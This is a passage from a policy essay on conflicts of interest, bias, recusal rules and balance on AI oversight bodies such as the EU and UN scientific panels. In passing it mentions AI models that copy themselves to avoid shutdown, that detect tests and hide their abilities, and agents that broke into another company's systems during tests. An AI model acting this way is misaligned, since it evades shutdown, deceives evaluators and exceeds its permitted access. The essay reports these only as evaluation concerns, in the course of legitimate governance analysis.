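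He also has influence outside the panel's meetings. In November he and his vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, met the AI Act's advisory forum and the board of national governments to discuss how the bodies could work together (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A chair who speaks for 60 experts can give the impression that they agree with him.

### Yoshua Bengio and the UN report

Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, is open about his views on AI risk. In July 2024, while chairing the international report on AI safety, he published *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, a long essay rebutting people who dismiss the risks. He wrote that he had spent a lot of time thinking about catastrophic risks. In the same passage, he said the report drew on a wide range of views from more than 70 experts and a panel from 30 countries, the EU and the UN. A chair with strong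 opinions can oversee a report that includes people who disagree with him, but readers then have to be able to see the disagreement.

Tucker and colleagues complained that the UN report's priorities matched the research of its prominent members, and thought readers couldn't see this. The UN panel's task includes recording where scientists disagree, but its report presented a broad consensus with a note that "no member endorses every point". It didn't list which points each member did not endorse. Tucker and colleagues asked the panel to publish how it selects priorities, what counts as consensus and how it treats minority positions. This information would be useful whether the panel's emphasis came from Bengio, from other members or from the evidence.

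In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) criticized the panel's report for defining AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio argued that this wording hides the people who design the systems, and thought it reflected Bengio's concern with AI that behaves in ways its designers didn't expect. Lawmakers who copy the definition might pay less attention to AI companies.

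The evidence for Bengio's influence on the definition is weak. Salvaggio traced it to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, whose 2019 definition referred to "human-defined objectives". The OECD dropped "human-defined" in November 2023, more than two years before the UN panel first met. Forty people from many disciplines agreed to the new version, and the same report also attributes harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment, as Salvaggio acknowledged.

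The critics also disagree about which side a chair alarmed about AI would favour. Salvaggio thought that warnings of extinction are free advertising for AI companies, because they make the products sound powerful. Companies that would want the candidate who signed the letter kept off a licensing board presumably expect her to be bad for business. Both effects are possible, but anyone applying a rule based on the direction of a candidate's bias would first have to determine whether her views help or hurt the companies.

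### David Sacks on the other side

David Sacks is the nearest recent example of an appointee criticised for dismissing AI risk. Waivers allowed him to advise the White House while keeping some investments. In August 2025 he wrote on X that the "doomer" predictions about AI had been wrong. That October he accused Anthropic of spreading fear to obtain regulations that suited it. Anthropic denied this, and people worried about AI safety objected that the president's main adviser on the subject was dismissing the danger.

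The formal complaints against Sacks, however, were about his investments and how many days he had worked. His job was to shape the president's policy, so his opinions were a reason to choose him, just as Michael Pertschuk's were a reason to choose him for the FTC. Sacks's opinions, like Christiano's, would matter more in someone who had to report whether a model had failed a test. Anyone who objects to only one of these two, Sacks or Christiano, should be able to explain the difference without mentioning which side either man is on.

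### What exclusion costs

Many of the people who know most about how a model might escape its makers' control took up the subject because they were worried. Others know the models well because they build them, and some of them think the worries are silly. Excluding both groups leaves the board to people with less direct knowledge. Kai Zenner, who wanted younger members on the EU panel, said in Tech Policy Press that he didn't want "a panel of retirees" out of touch with the development of the latest models.

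The American testing centre shows that a replacement can be hard to keep. Collin Burns reportedly lost the top job there over a tie to Anthropic, not an opinion, but excluding someone for their views could cause the same problem. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned that July after about three months, according to *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026), a report on a Ukrainian news site. Fall's reasons weren't public, and ABC News reported that the centre still had no permanent leader by November.

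A ban on strong views would also reward silence, as Justice Rehnquist warned about judges. A researcher who hoped for a seat on a board would avoid publishing an estimate of the risk, and the public would lose an honest, informed opinion.

Without members who have their own view of the danger, a board is likely to rely on the companies' view. Even the UN's expert panel found this hard to avoid. Tucker and colleagues pointed out that the panel warned in its report against letting developers assess their own systems, but based many of its claims about what AI can do on evidence from developers or groups close to them.

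A board that knows too little to decide also favours one side, and the law determines which. If companies may release a model unless the board objects, an undecided board lets the release go ahead, as the sceptic who puts the risk at 1% would. If companies need permission first, an undecided board blocks the release, as the alarmed member would.

### What inclusion costs

In the calculation about the two members, we assumed that somebody had already run the test. A member with strong views can influence the board earlier, by deciding which tests it runs. An alarmed chair may spend the year's budget on testing whether models can copy themselves to other computers, while a dismissive one may spend it on testing whether they discriminate against job applicants. Members can't update their estimates on evidence the board never collects. So even a member who would respond perfectly to any result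 can push the board in one direction by choosing the questions, and the closed-mind test would not identify her.

The remedy is to control the agenda, which is easier than controlling members' opinions. Members of the EU panel can propose topics and then discuss them with the AI Office. A licensing board could reserve part of its testing budget for questions chosen by the members who lost the vote on the main programme.

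Governments may also choose results in advance by appointing members with strong views. Suppose each member of a five-person board votes to refuse a licence if they put the risk above 50%. A minister who likes AI companies has appointed three people who start at 1% and two who start at 50%. The model fails its test, which raises the first three to 17% and the other two to 95%, so the board licenses it by three votes to two. If the next minister replaces one of the three with someone who starts at 50%, the same test result leads to refusal by three votes to two. Every member has reasoned correctly in both cases. A second failed test would have led either board to refuse unanimously, so a faction has most power when the board decides on little evidence.

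The public may stop trusting a body that seems to belong to one camp, even if its decisions are sound. AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the social effects of automated systems, complained in a 2025 position paper that debates about AI give too much attention to both extreme optimists and extreme pessimists. People who agree may not be reassured by a panel with equal numbers of each. They would want a member who thinks both camps are asking the wrong question, and whose view can't be expressed as an estimate of AI risk such as 1% or 50%.

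### What to ask a candidate

A body that allows strong views still needs to identify candidates who can't revise them. It could start by checking whether a candidate has changed her mind in public. Yoshua Bengio would do well on this test, since he began warning of catastrophe in 2023 after a long career helping to build the technology.

But few experts reverse themselves completely. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had run joint studies with their opponents whether anyone had changed their beliefs as a result. About 34% said someone had, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did. A selection panel should therefore give credit for smaller changes, such as a published correction or a narrower claim.

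It should also ask why a candidate changed her estimate. In the 2023 debate, one of the most informative things for both groups was whether their peers would change their views. A candidate who moved from 1% to 30% when everyone in her department did may have been following her colleagues. Someone may also have kept the same estimate throughout because it was right from the start.

A better test is to ask candidates in advance what evidence would change their minds, because this doesn't depend on their past. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its participants which events by 2030 would most change their estimates of the risk. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would become more worried if this were found, and the concerned group would become less worried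 if it weren't. The sceptics generally wanted demonstrations rather than theory. A sceptical candidate in late 2026 ought to be able to say what she makes of the AI agents that broke into another company's systems during tests at OpenAI, and whether she would have predicted the break-in.

Naming the evidence won't make colleagues agree. The institute expected that question to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2. The concerned group was also more interested in evidence about progress on making AI safe, while the sceptics were more interested in evidence about lethal technologies and power-seeking AI systems.

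The board can use the same test after appointment. Before anyone sees a result, each member writes down how many times more likely a dangerous model is to fail than a safe one. Suppose the sceptic writes 20, the model fails, and he then lowers the number to 2. His estimate that the model is dangerous rises from 1% to only 2%, when his original number would have raised it to 17%. The alarmed member might likewise dismiss a pass by deciding that the model must have been hiding its ability. Either could be right, since tests have faults and some models can detect when they are being tested. But each would have to explain the change to colleagues who had read the original number, and a member who found a new excuse after every unwelcome result would be showing a closed mind.

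A selection panel should also ask whether the candidate has promised anyone a result. A candidate at 50% who has promised nothing will license the model in the example if it passes the test and the threshold is 50%. If she has told a campaign group that she will refuse every licence, the test result won't affect her decision, and she should not have the seat. The same applies to a sceptic who has assured a minister that he will never hold up a release.

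## Choosing between exclusion, recusal, waiver and balance

A candidate can answer all of those questions well and still have a husband at a rival firm and remember her old company's secrets in detail. The board then has to decide whether she may serve, and on what terms. Excluding her ends the conflict, but the board loses her help. Recusal removes her vote on some matters, but not her knowledge or her influence over colleagues. A waiver or a balanced membership leaves the conflict in place, so any protection has to come from the waiver's conditions or from colleagues who challenge her.

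### Where recusal stops working

Recusal suits a member whose conflicts are few and easy to separate from the rest of the work. It works less well if, for example, four of the board's 20 licence applications come from a member's old company and another five from her husband's employer, because she can then help decide only 11 of them.

AI bodies meet this problem quickly because so few companies make the most advanced models. According to the European Commission, the AI Office's questions about escaped models, which the EU panel helped to write, covered the same subjects for OpenAI and Anthropic. A panel member with a tie to Anthropic could hardly have helped to write the questions for OpenAI without also influencing those for Anthropic.

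A chair's conflict of interest is harder to manage than an ordinary member's. Chairs influence what reaches the agenda and who does the work, so a chair who leaves the room for one item may have picked the members who handle it. On the EU panel, the European Commission consults the chair before assigning members to a task. Its regulation provides for a vice-chair but doesn't specify when the vice-chair must take over.

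Peter de Cure chaired Australia's Tax Practitioners Board, which regulates tax advisers, during an investigation involving KPMG, an accounting firm with which he had previous ties. Tse (2026), in *TPB managing conflict of interest issues ‘appropriately’, chair tells inquiry*, reported that he assured a senator that the board was managing any potential conflict carefully. Even if a chair in that position never sees the file, knowing who runs the board may influence the staff working on it.

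Recusal also fails if the harm comes from reading the documents, because a member who stands aside after studying a competitor's test results has still read them. The EU regulation deals with this by limiting who can read them. When the panel asks for a company's documents, only the rapporteur (the member leading the task) and the contributors, normally two, may see them, and only for a limited time. The other 57 members can't leak or exploit documents they never receive, even if nobody has noticed that they have a conflict.

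### A test for conflicts that are too large

In September 2026, after Matt Clifford took a job at Anthropic while chairing ARIA, Chi Onwurah asked whether some conflicts were too big for recusal. Three days later another committee of MPs, the Business and Trade Committee, asked the government what criteria it had used to decide that the risks were manageable, and asked it to publish its assessments (*Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA*, 2026).

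McDonald, the science minister, gave Onwurah no criteria in his reply, but he named the code of conduct that officials had followed. He also wrote that they had kept the safeguards under review to see whether these were workable given ARIA's programme, while allowing Clifford to "discharge full responsibilities". This offers a partial test, under which a conflict is too large to manage with safeguards if they prevent the chair from doing the job.

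A fuller test would be that a conflict is too large for recusal if the member could still affect the matter after leaving the room, or would have to leave so often that the body needs somebody else. An appointing body could check this with four questions:

1. What share of last year's decisions would the member have missed?
2. Can the body decide the remaining matters without in effect deciding the ones the member has left?
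3. Does the member control the agenda, the staff or the choice of who does the work?
4. Will the member see information that an employer or relative could use?

Any cut-off for the first question is arbitrary, but a member who would miss more than a third of the decisions is probably the wrong appointment. Changing the role can sometimes solve problems under the other three questions. For example, a chair can become an ordinary member, or the board can send its confidential papers to fewer people. If no such change is possible, the member has to give up either the tie or the seat.

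If her old company were the only problem, the candidate would miss 20% of the applications and pass the first question. Including her husband's employer raises that to 45%, so she would fail. Clifford had difficulty with the third and fourth questions because he led an agency that funds AI research while working for a company that could use what he learned there. A trustee of Anthropic's trust who was negotiating for a job at Anthropic would fail the first question completely.

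### How recusals change a vote

Recusals can also change a decision by reducing the number of votes. The EU panel's strongest power is the qualified alert, a formal warning that a general-purpose AI model may pose a risk across the EU. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, an alert allows the Commission to demand documents, evaluate the model and request changes, and can lead to stricter duties for the company. The regulation requires a simple majority "of the members" for an alert, which is 31 of 60. A rapporteur who wants the Commission to request information from a company needs the support of a third of the members, or 20.

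Members who stand aside are still members, so on the most natural reading they stay in the total. The table compares that reading with a rule that leaves them out.

| Members recused | Alert, if they stay in the count | Alert, if they leave it | Information request, if they stay | Information request, if they leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 of 60 | 31 of 60 | 20 of 60 | 20 of 60 |
| 10 | 31 of the other 50 | 26 of 50 | 20 of the other 50 | 17 of 50 |
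| 20 | 31 of the other 40 | 21 of 40 | 20 of the other 40 | 14 of 40 |
| 29 | All of the other 31 | 16 of 31 | 20 of the other 31 | 11 of 31 |
| 30 | Impossible | 16 of 30 | 20 of the other 30 | 10 of 30 |
| 40 | Impossible | 11 of 20 | All of the other 20 | 7 of 20 |
| 41 | Impossible | 10 of 19 | Impossible | 7 of 19 |

On a panel of 60, if recused members still count when the voting threshold is calculated, 30 recusals make an alert impossible and 41 make an information request impossible. If they don't count, recusals alone can't block either one as long as someone remains to vote, but with 40 members recused, 11 people could issue an alert in the whole panel's name.

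Thirty recusals are unlikely on a panel whose members can't work for AI companies, but even a few can change the result if recused members stay in the count, because standing aside then has the same effect as voting no. Suppose 34 members favour an alert and 26 oppose it. The alert fails by one vote if four supporters stand aside, but still passes if four opponents do. The rule therefore favours the company, even though it looks neutral.

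Taking recused members out of the count treats supporters and opponents alike. The alert would then fail if at least eight of its 34 supporters stood aside. Recusals among opponents would also start to matter. An alert with 28 supporters and 32 opponents would pass if five opponents stood aside. Requiring a minimum number of eligible voters, perhaps half the panel, would prevent a few remaining members from deciding for everyone.

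The regulation leaves the details of voting to the panel's rules of procedure, which the European Commission must publish. The Commission's web page on the panel, last updated on 5 November 2026, has members' biographies and declarations of interest but no rules of procedure, so it doesn't show how the panel counts recused members. The rules can add "more specific procedures", but that probably doesn't allow the panel to lower the majority that the regulation sets for alerts.

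They can also provide for a silence procedure, under which a proposal typically passes unless members object by a deadline. If the panel treated a recused member's silence as consent, recusal would have the same effect as voting yes.

### When nobody else can decide

Sometimes a conflict affects everyone who could decide a matter. In the late 1970s Congress passed four laws that stopped or reduced scheduled pay rises for senior officials, including federal judges. A group of judges sued because the Constitution forbids cutting judges' pay while they are in office. Every federal judge had a financial interest in the result, so section 455, read literally, disqualified them all.

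In *United States v. Will* (1980), the Supreme Court decided the case anyway under the rule of necessity, which requires a judge with a personal interest to hear a case if nobody else can. The Court traced the rule to an English case of 1430, which allowed the Chancellor of Oxford to judge a dispute in which he was a party because there was no provision for another judge. It held that Congress had not meant section 455 to abolish the rule. The judges won on two of the four laws.

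A small pool of experts does not make those with conflicts necessary if others are available, though AI bodies will be tempted to rely on necessity anyway. If 12 people understand a new training method and nine of them have ties to its inventor, a board can ask the other three, even if they are busy, expensive or slightly less good. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar position in the Hopveus case, when it refused to let the medicines agency use a wish for more experts as a pretext.

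Necessity excuses a conflict of interest only for the step that nobody else can take. In *Dimes*, the Lord Chancellor's shares in the canal company invalidated his decree. But the judges who advised the House of Lords accepted his signature on an order allowing the appeal to proceed, because no one else could sign it. Similarly, an AI board may need a conflicted expert to explain a training method but not to vote, so it can hear the explanation and then ask the expert to leave.

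A government can avoid most cases of necessity by appointing alternates in advance. The EU panel's reserve list only replaces dismissed members, so it doesn't provide a substitute for a single vote. A body that grants a waiver because it needs a particular expert should record whom else it asked, because an expert described as indispensable may only have been the first to respond.

### Disclosure and a jar of coins

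*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) describes an experiment that measured how much worse disclosure can make advice. In it, 147 students played either estimators or advisers. Estimators saw jars of coins briefly and from a distance, and earned money for guessing the value accurately. Advisers examined the jars closely and suggested a figure. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, and others earned more when the estimator guessed high. Estimators learned about the second arrangement in only one version of the experiment.

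| How the adviser earned money | Average suggestion | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| High estimates, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| High estimates, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure led the advisers to raise their suggestions by another $4.00. The estimators became more suspicious and took $6.02 off the suggestion instead of $3.35, but this extra $2.67 was less than the increase, so their estimates ended up $1.33 higher than without disclosure. Cain and colleagues thought that the advisers felt freer to exaggerate and also expected the estimators to discount their advice.

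In later experiments, disclosure worked better under some conditions. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The Burden of Disclosure*, found that people feel pressure to follow a conflicted adviser partly because they fear that refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure fell when the disclosure came from a third party or when people could decide in private. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict, and many turned it down when they knew they would have to disclose it. Sah (2019) found that advice was less biased after disclosure in settings with a strong professional norm of putting clients first.

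Scientists on a panel are better placed to judge a colleague's claims than students guessing the value of coins are to judge the advice they get, because panel members know the subject, meet repeatedly and can challenge each other directly. But the public reading the panel's report is in much the same position as the students. A reader who learns that a member owns shares in Acme can't tell whether to discount the report by 2% or by half.

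A body that relies on declarations alone, as the UN panel's founding rules would allow, leaves that calculation to whoever reads them. It would do better to give each declaration to somebody who can order a recusal. Disclosure also seems to help most before a person has accepted the tie. The EU regulation requires members to update their declarations when their circumstances change. Requiring them to declare a proposed consultancy before signing the contract would give them a reason to refuse it.

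### Who decides that a member must stand aside

Members know most about their own ties but are badly placed to judge them. *Of Principles and Pens* (Steinman, Shlipak and McPhee, 2001) surveyed trainee doctors about gifts and visits from drug companies. Sixty-one percent said such contact didn't influence their own prescribing, but only 16% believed that other doctors were equally unaffected. Many of them must have misjudged either themselves or other doctors. Members should therefore have a duty to raise possible conflicts, but someone else should have the final say. American judges have often had the final say on their own conflicts.

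A chair can rule quickly on a member's conflicts of interest and usually knows the member's work. But the chair may want to keep an ally's vote or exclude an opponent's, and someone else has to rule on the chair's own conflicts.

Colleagues who rule on a member's recusal know the subject better than an ethics official does, but they also know how the member is likely to vote. When the FTC's other commissioners ruled on whether Lina Khan could take part in the Meta case, the two from her party supported her and the one from outside it dissented. All three may have been sincere, but the result would have been easier to trust if it had come from people with no vote in the case. Colleagues with similar ties may also be lenient because they could face the same decision about themselves.

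An ethics office doesn't vote, but its independence still depends on whom it works for. The EU panel's secretariat, which identifies and manages members' conflicts, comes from the AI Office and the Commission's research service. The AI Office also receives the panel's alerts. An official who didn't want a particular alert could scrutinize its supporters' declarations of interest more closely than other members'. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but an office outside the Commission would remove the opportunity.

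Outside review can be slow. The European Ombudsman's notice of its case about Jim Hagemann Snabe's appointment as AI envoy, *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026), is dated 12 November, about halfway through his term. The Ombudsman can criticise an appointment but can't cancel it.

It is probably best to have the member declare the tie, an outside ethics office give written advice within days, and the members without a conflict follow that advice unless they publish both the advice and their reasons for departing from it. Colleagues could still correct an ethics official who had misunderstood the technology, but they would have to do so publicly.

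### Recusal requests as a tactic

A company may ask for a recusal because it fears bias, or because it wants a delay or a friendlier panel, as Amazon and Facebook may have wanted when they objected to Khan. If recused members of the EU panel still count toward its total, a company facing an alert with 34 supporters would need to get only four of them recused to defeat it.

Companies can also create the conflicts they complain about. In a divorce, one spouse may consult every good lawyer in town so that none of them can represent the other. An AI company could similarly offer research money to the university departments of its most likely critics. An oversight body can reduce this risk by telling members to refuse new money from companies under review. It should also disregard a gift to a member's university that the member neither sought nor benefits from.

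Deadlines prevent a company from saving an objection until it sees how the case is going, as Marquette could in the *Cement Institute* case. An AI board could require objections within 14 days of the company learning the relevant fact. Section 144 of title 28 of the United States Code has another useful restriction, which applies to objections against federal trial judges. A party may file only one affidavit of bias in a case, and its lawyer must certify that it is made in good faith.

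Written reasons also help, because a company that has to identify the tie and explain how it could affect the decision can't rely on insinuation. Publishing the ruling lets later companies see which objections fail. The board should normally continue its preparatory work while an objection is pending. If the objection succeeds, an alternate should take the member's place so that the company doesn't simply face one fewer vote against it.

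Objections should still be able to succeed. D&A Pharma had an obvious commercial motive for challenging the experts in the Hopveus case, and the Court of Justice agreed with the company. A company's motive is a reason to check its claim carefully, but it doesn't show that the claim is wrong.

### Why balance works for opinions and not for money

Suppose a three-person board must decide whether Acme's model is safe. Acme has bribed one member to say yes, and a competitor has bribed another to say no. The board is balanced because the bribed votes cancel out, but it has lost the judgement of two members, and the third makes every decision alone. If an honest member is right 70% of the time, so is this board. Three honest members who judged independently and voted by majority would be right about 78% of the time.

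Most financial interests are much weaker than a bribe, but they work the same way. Owning shares in Acme gives a member a reason to want its model licensed, but it isn't evidence that the model is safe. She can't offer her shares as an argument for licensing, so her colleagues can't rebut it. She will offer other arguments instead, and discussing those won't reduce her financial interest in the outcome.

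Opinions are different because they usually come with reasons that other people can test. A second failed safety test could persuade even the sceptical member to refuse a licence, but further failures would not change the vote of a member whom Acme was paying to approve it.

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) found evidence for mixing opinions in an experiment. They gave 135 groups of three a hiring decision in which each person held only some of the relevant facts. Groups whose members all began by preferring the same wrong candidate almost never found the best one. Groups that began with different preferences did better, even if nobody had preferred the best candidate at the start, largely because they discussed the facts more thoroughly. This task was easier than forecasting what AI will do, and the participants had no careers invested in their first choice. Balance gives members the chance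 to correct one another, but they may not use it. The experts in the 2023 debate on AI risk barely changed each other's minds.

The AI Act's advisory forum balances interests, which is reasonable because its job is to tell the Commission what different groups want. But a compromise between those groups doesn't establish whether a model is safe.

One objection to balance is that it can make expert opinion look evenly split when it isn't. *Balance as Bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) examined 636 articles on global warming in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to warming and the view that it was entirely natural, although climate scientists overwhelmingly held the first. A panel with one member from each camp would have misled the public in the same way.

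A balanced panel should reflect the range of opinion among people who have studied the question, which doesn't require equal numbers on each side. That range varies by question. AI researchers are divided on the general risk of catastrophe. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. But if the question is whether a particular model broke out of its test environment last July, the logs may settle it, and the panel would then have no need to represent opposing views.

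A panel can also give a minority a hearing without giving it half the votes, and can publish how many members held each view. But somebody has to decide who counts as having studied the question, and a government that makes that decision can bias the panel before it appoints anyone. It should have to publish its criteria and its reasons for them.
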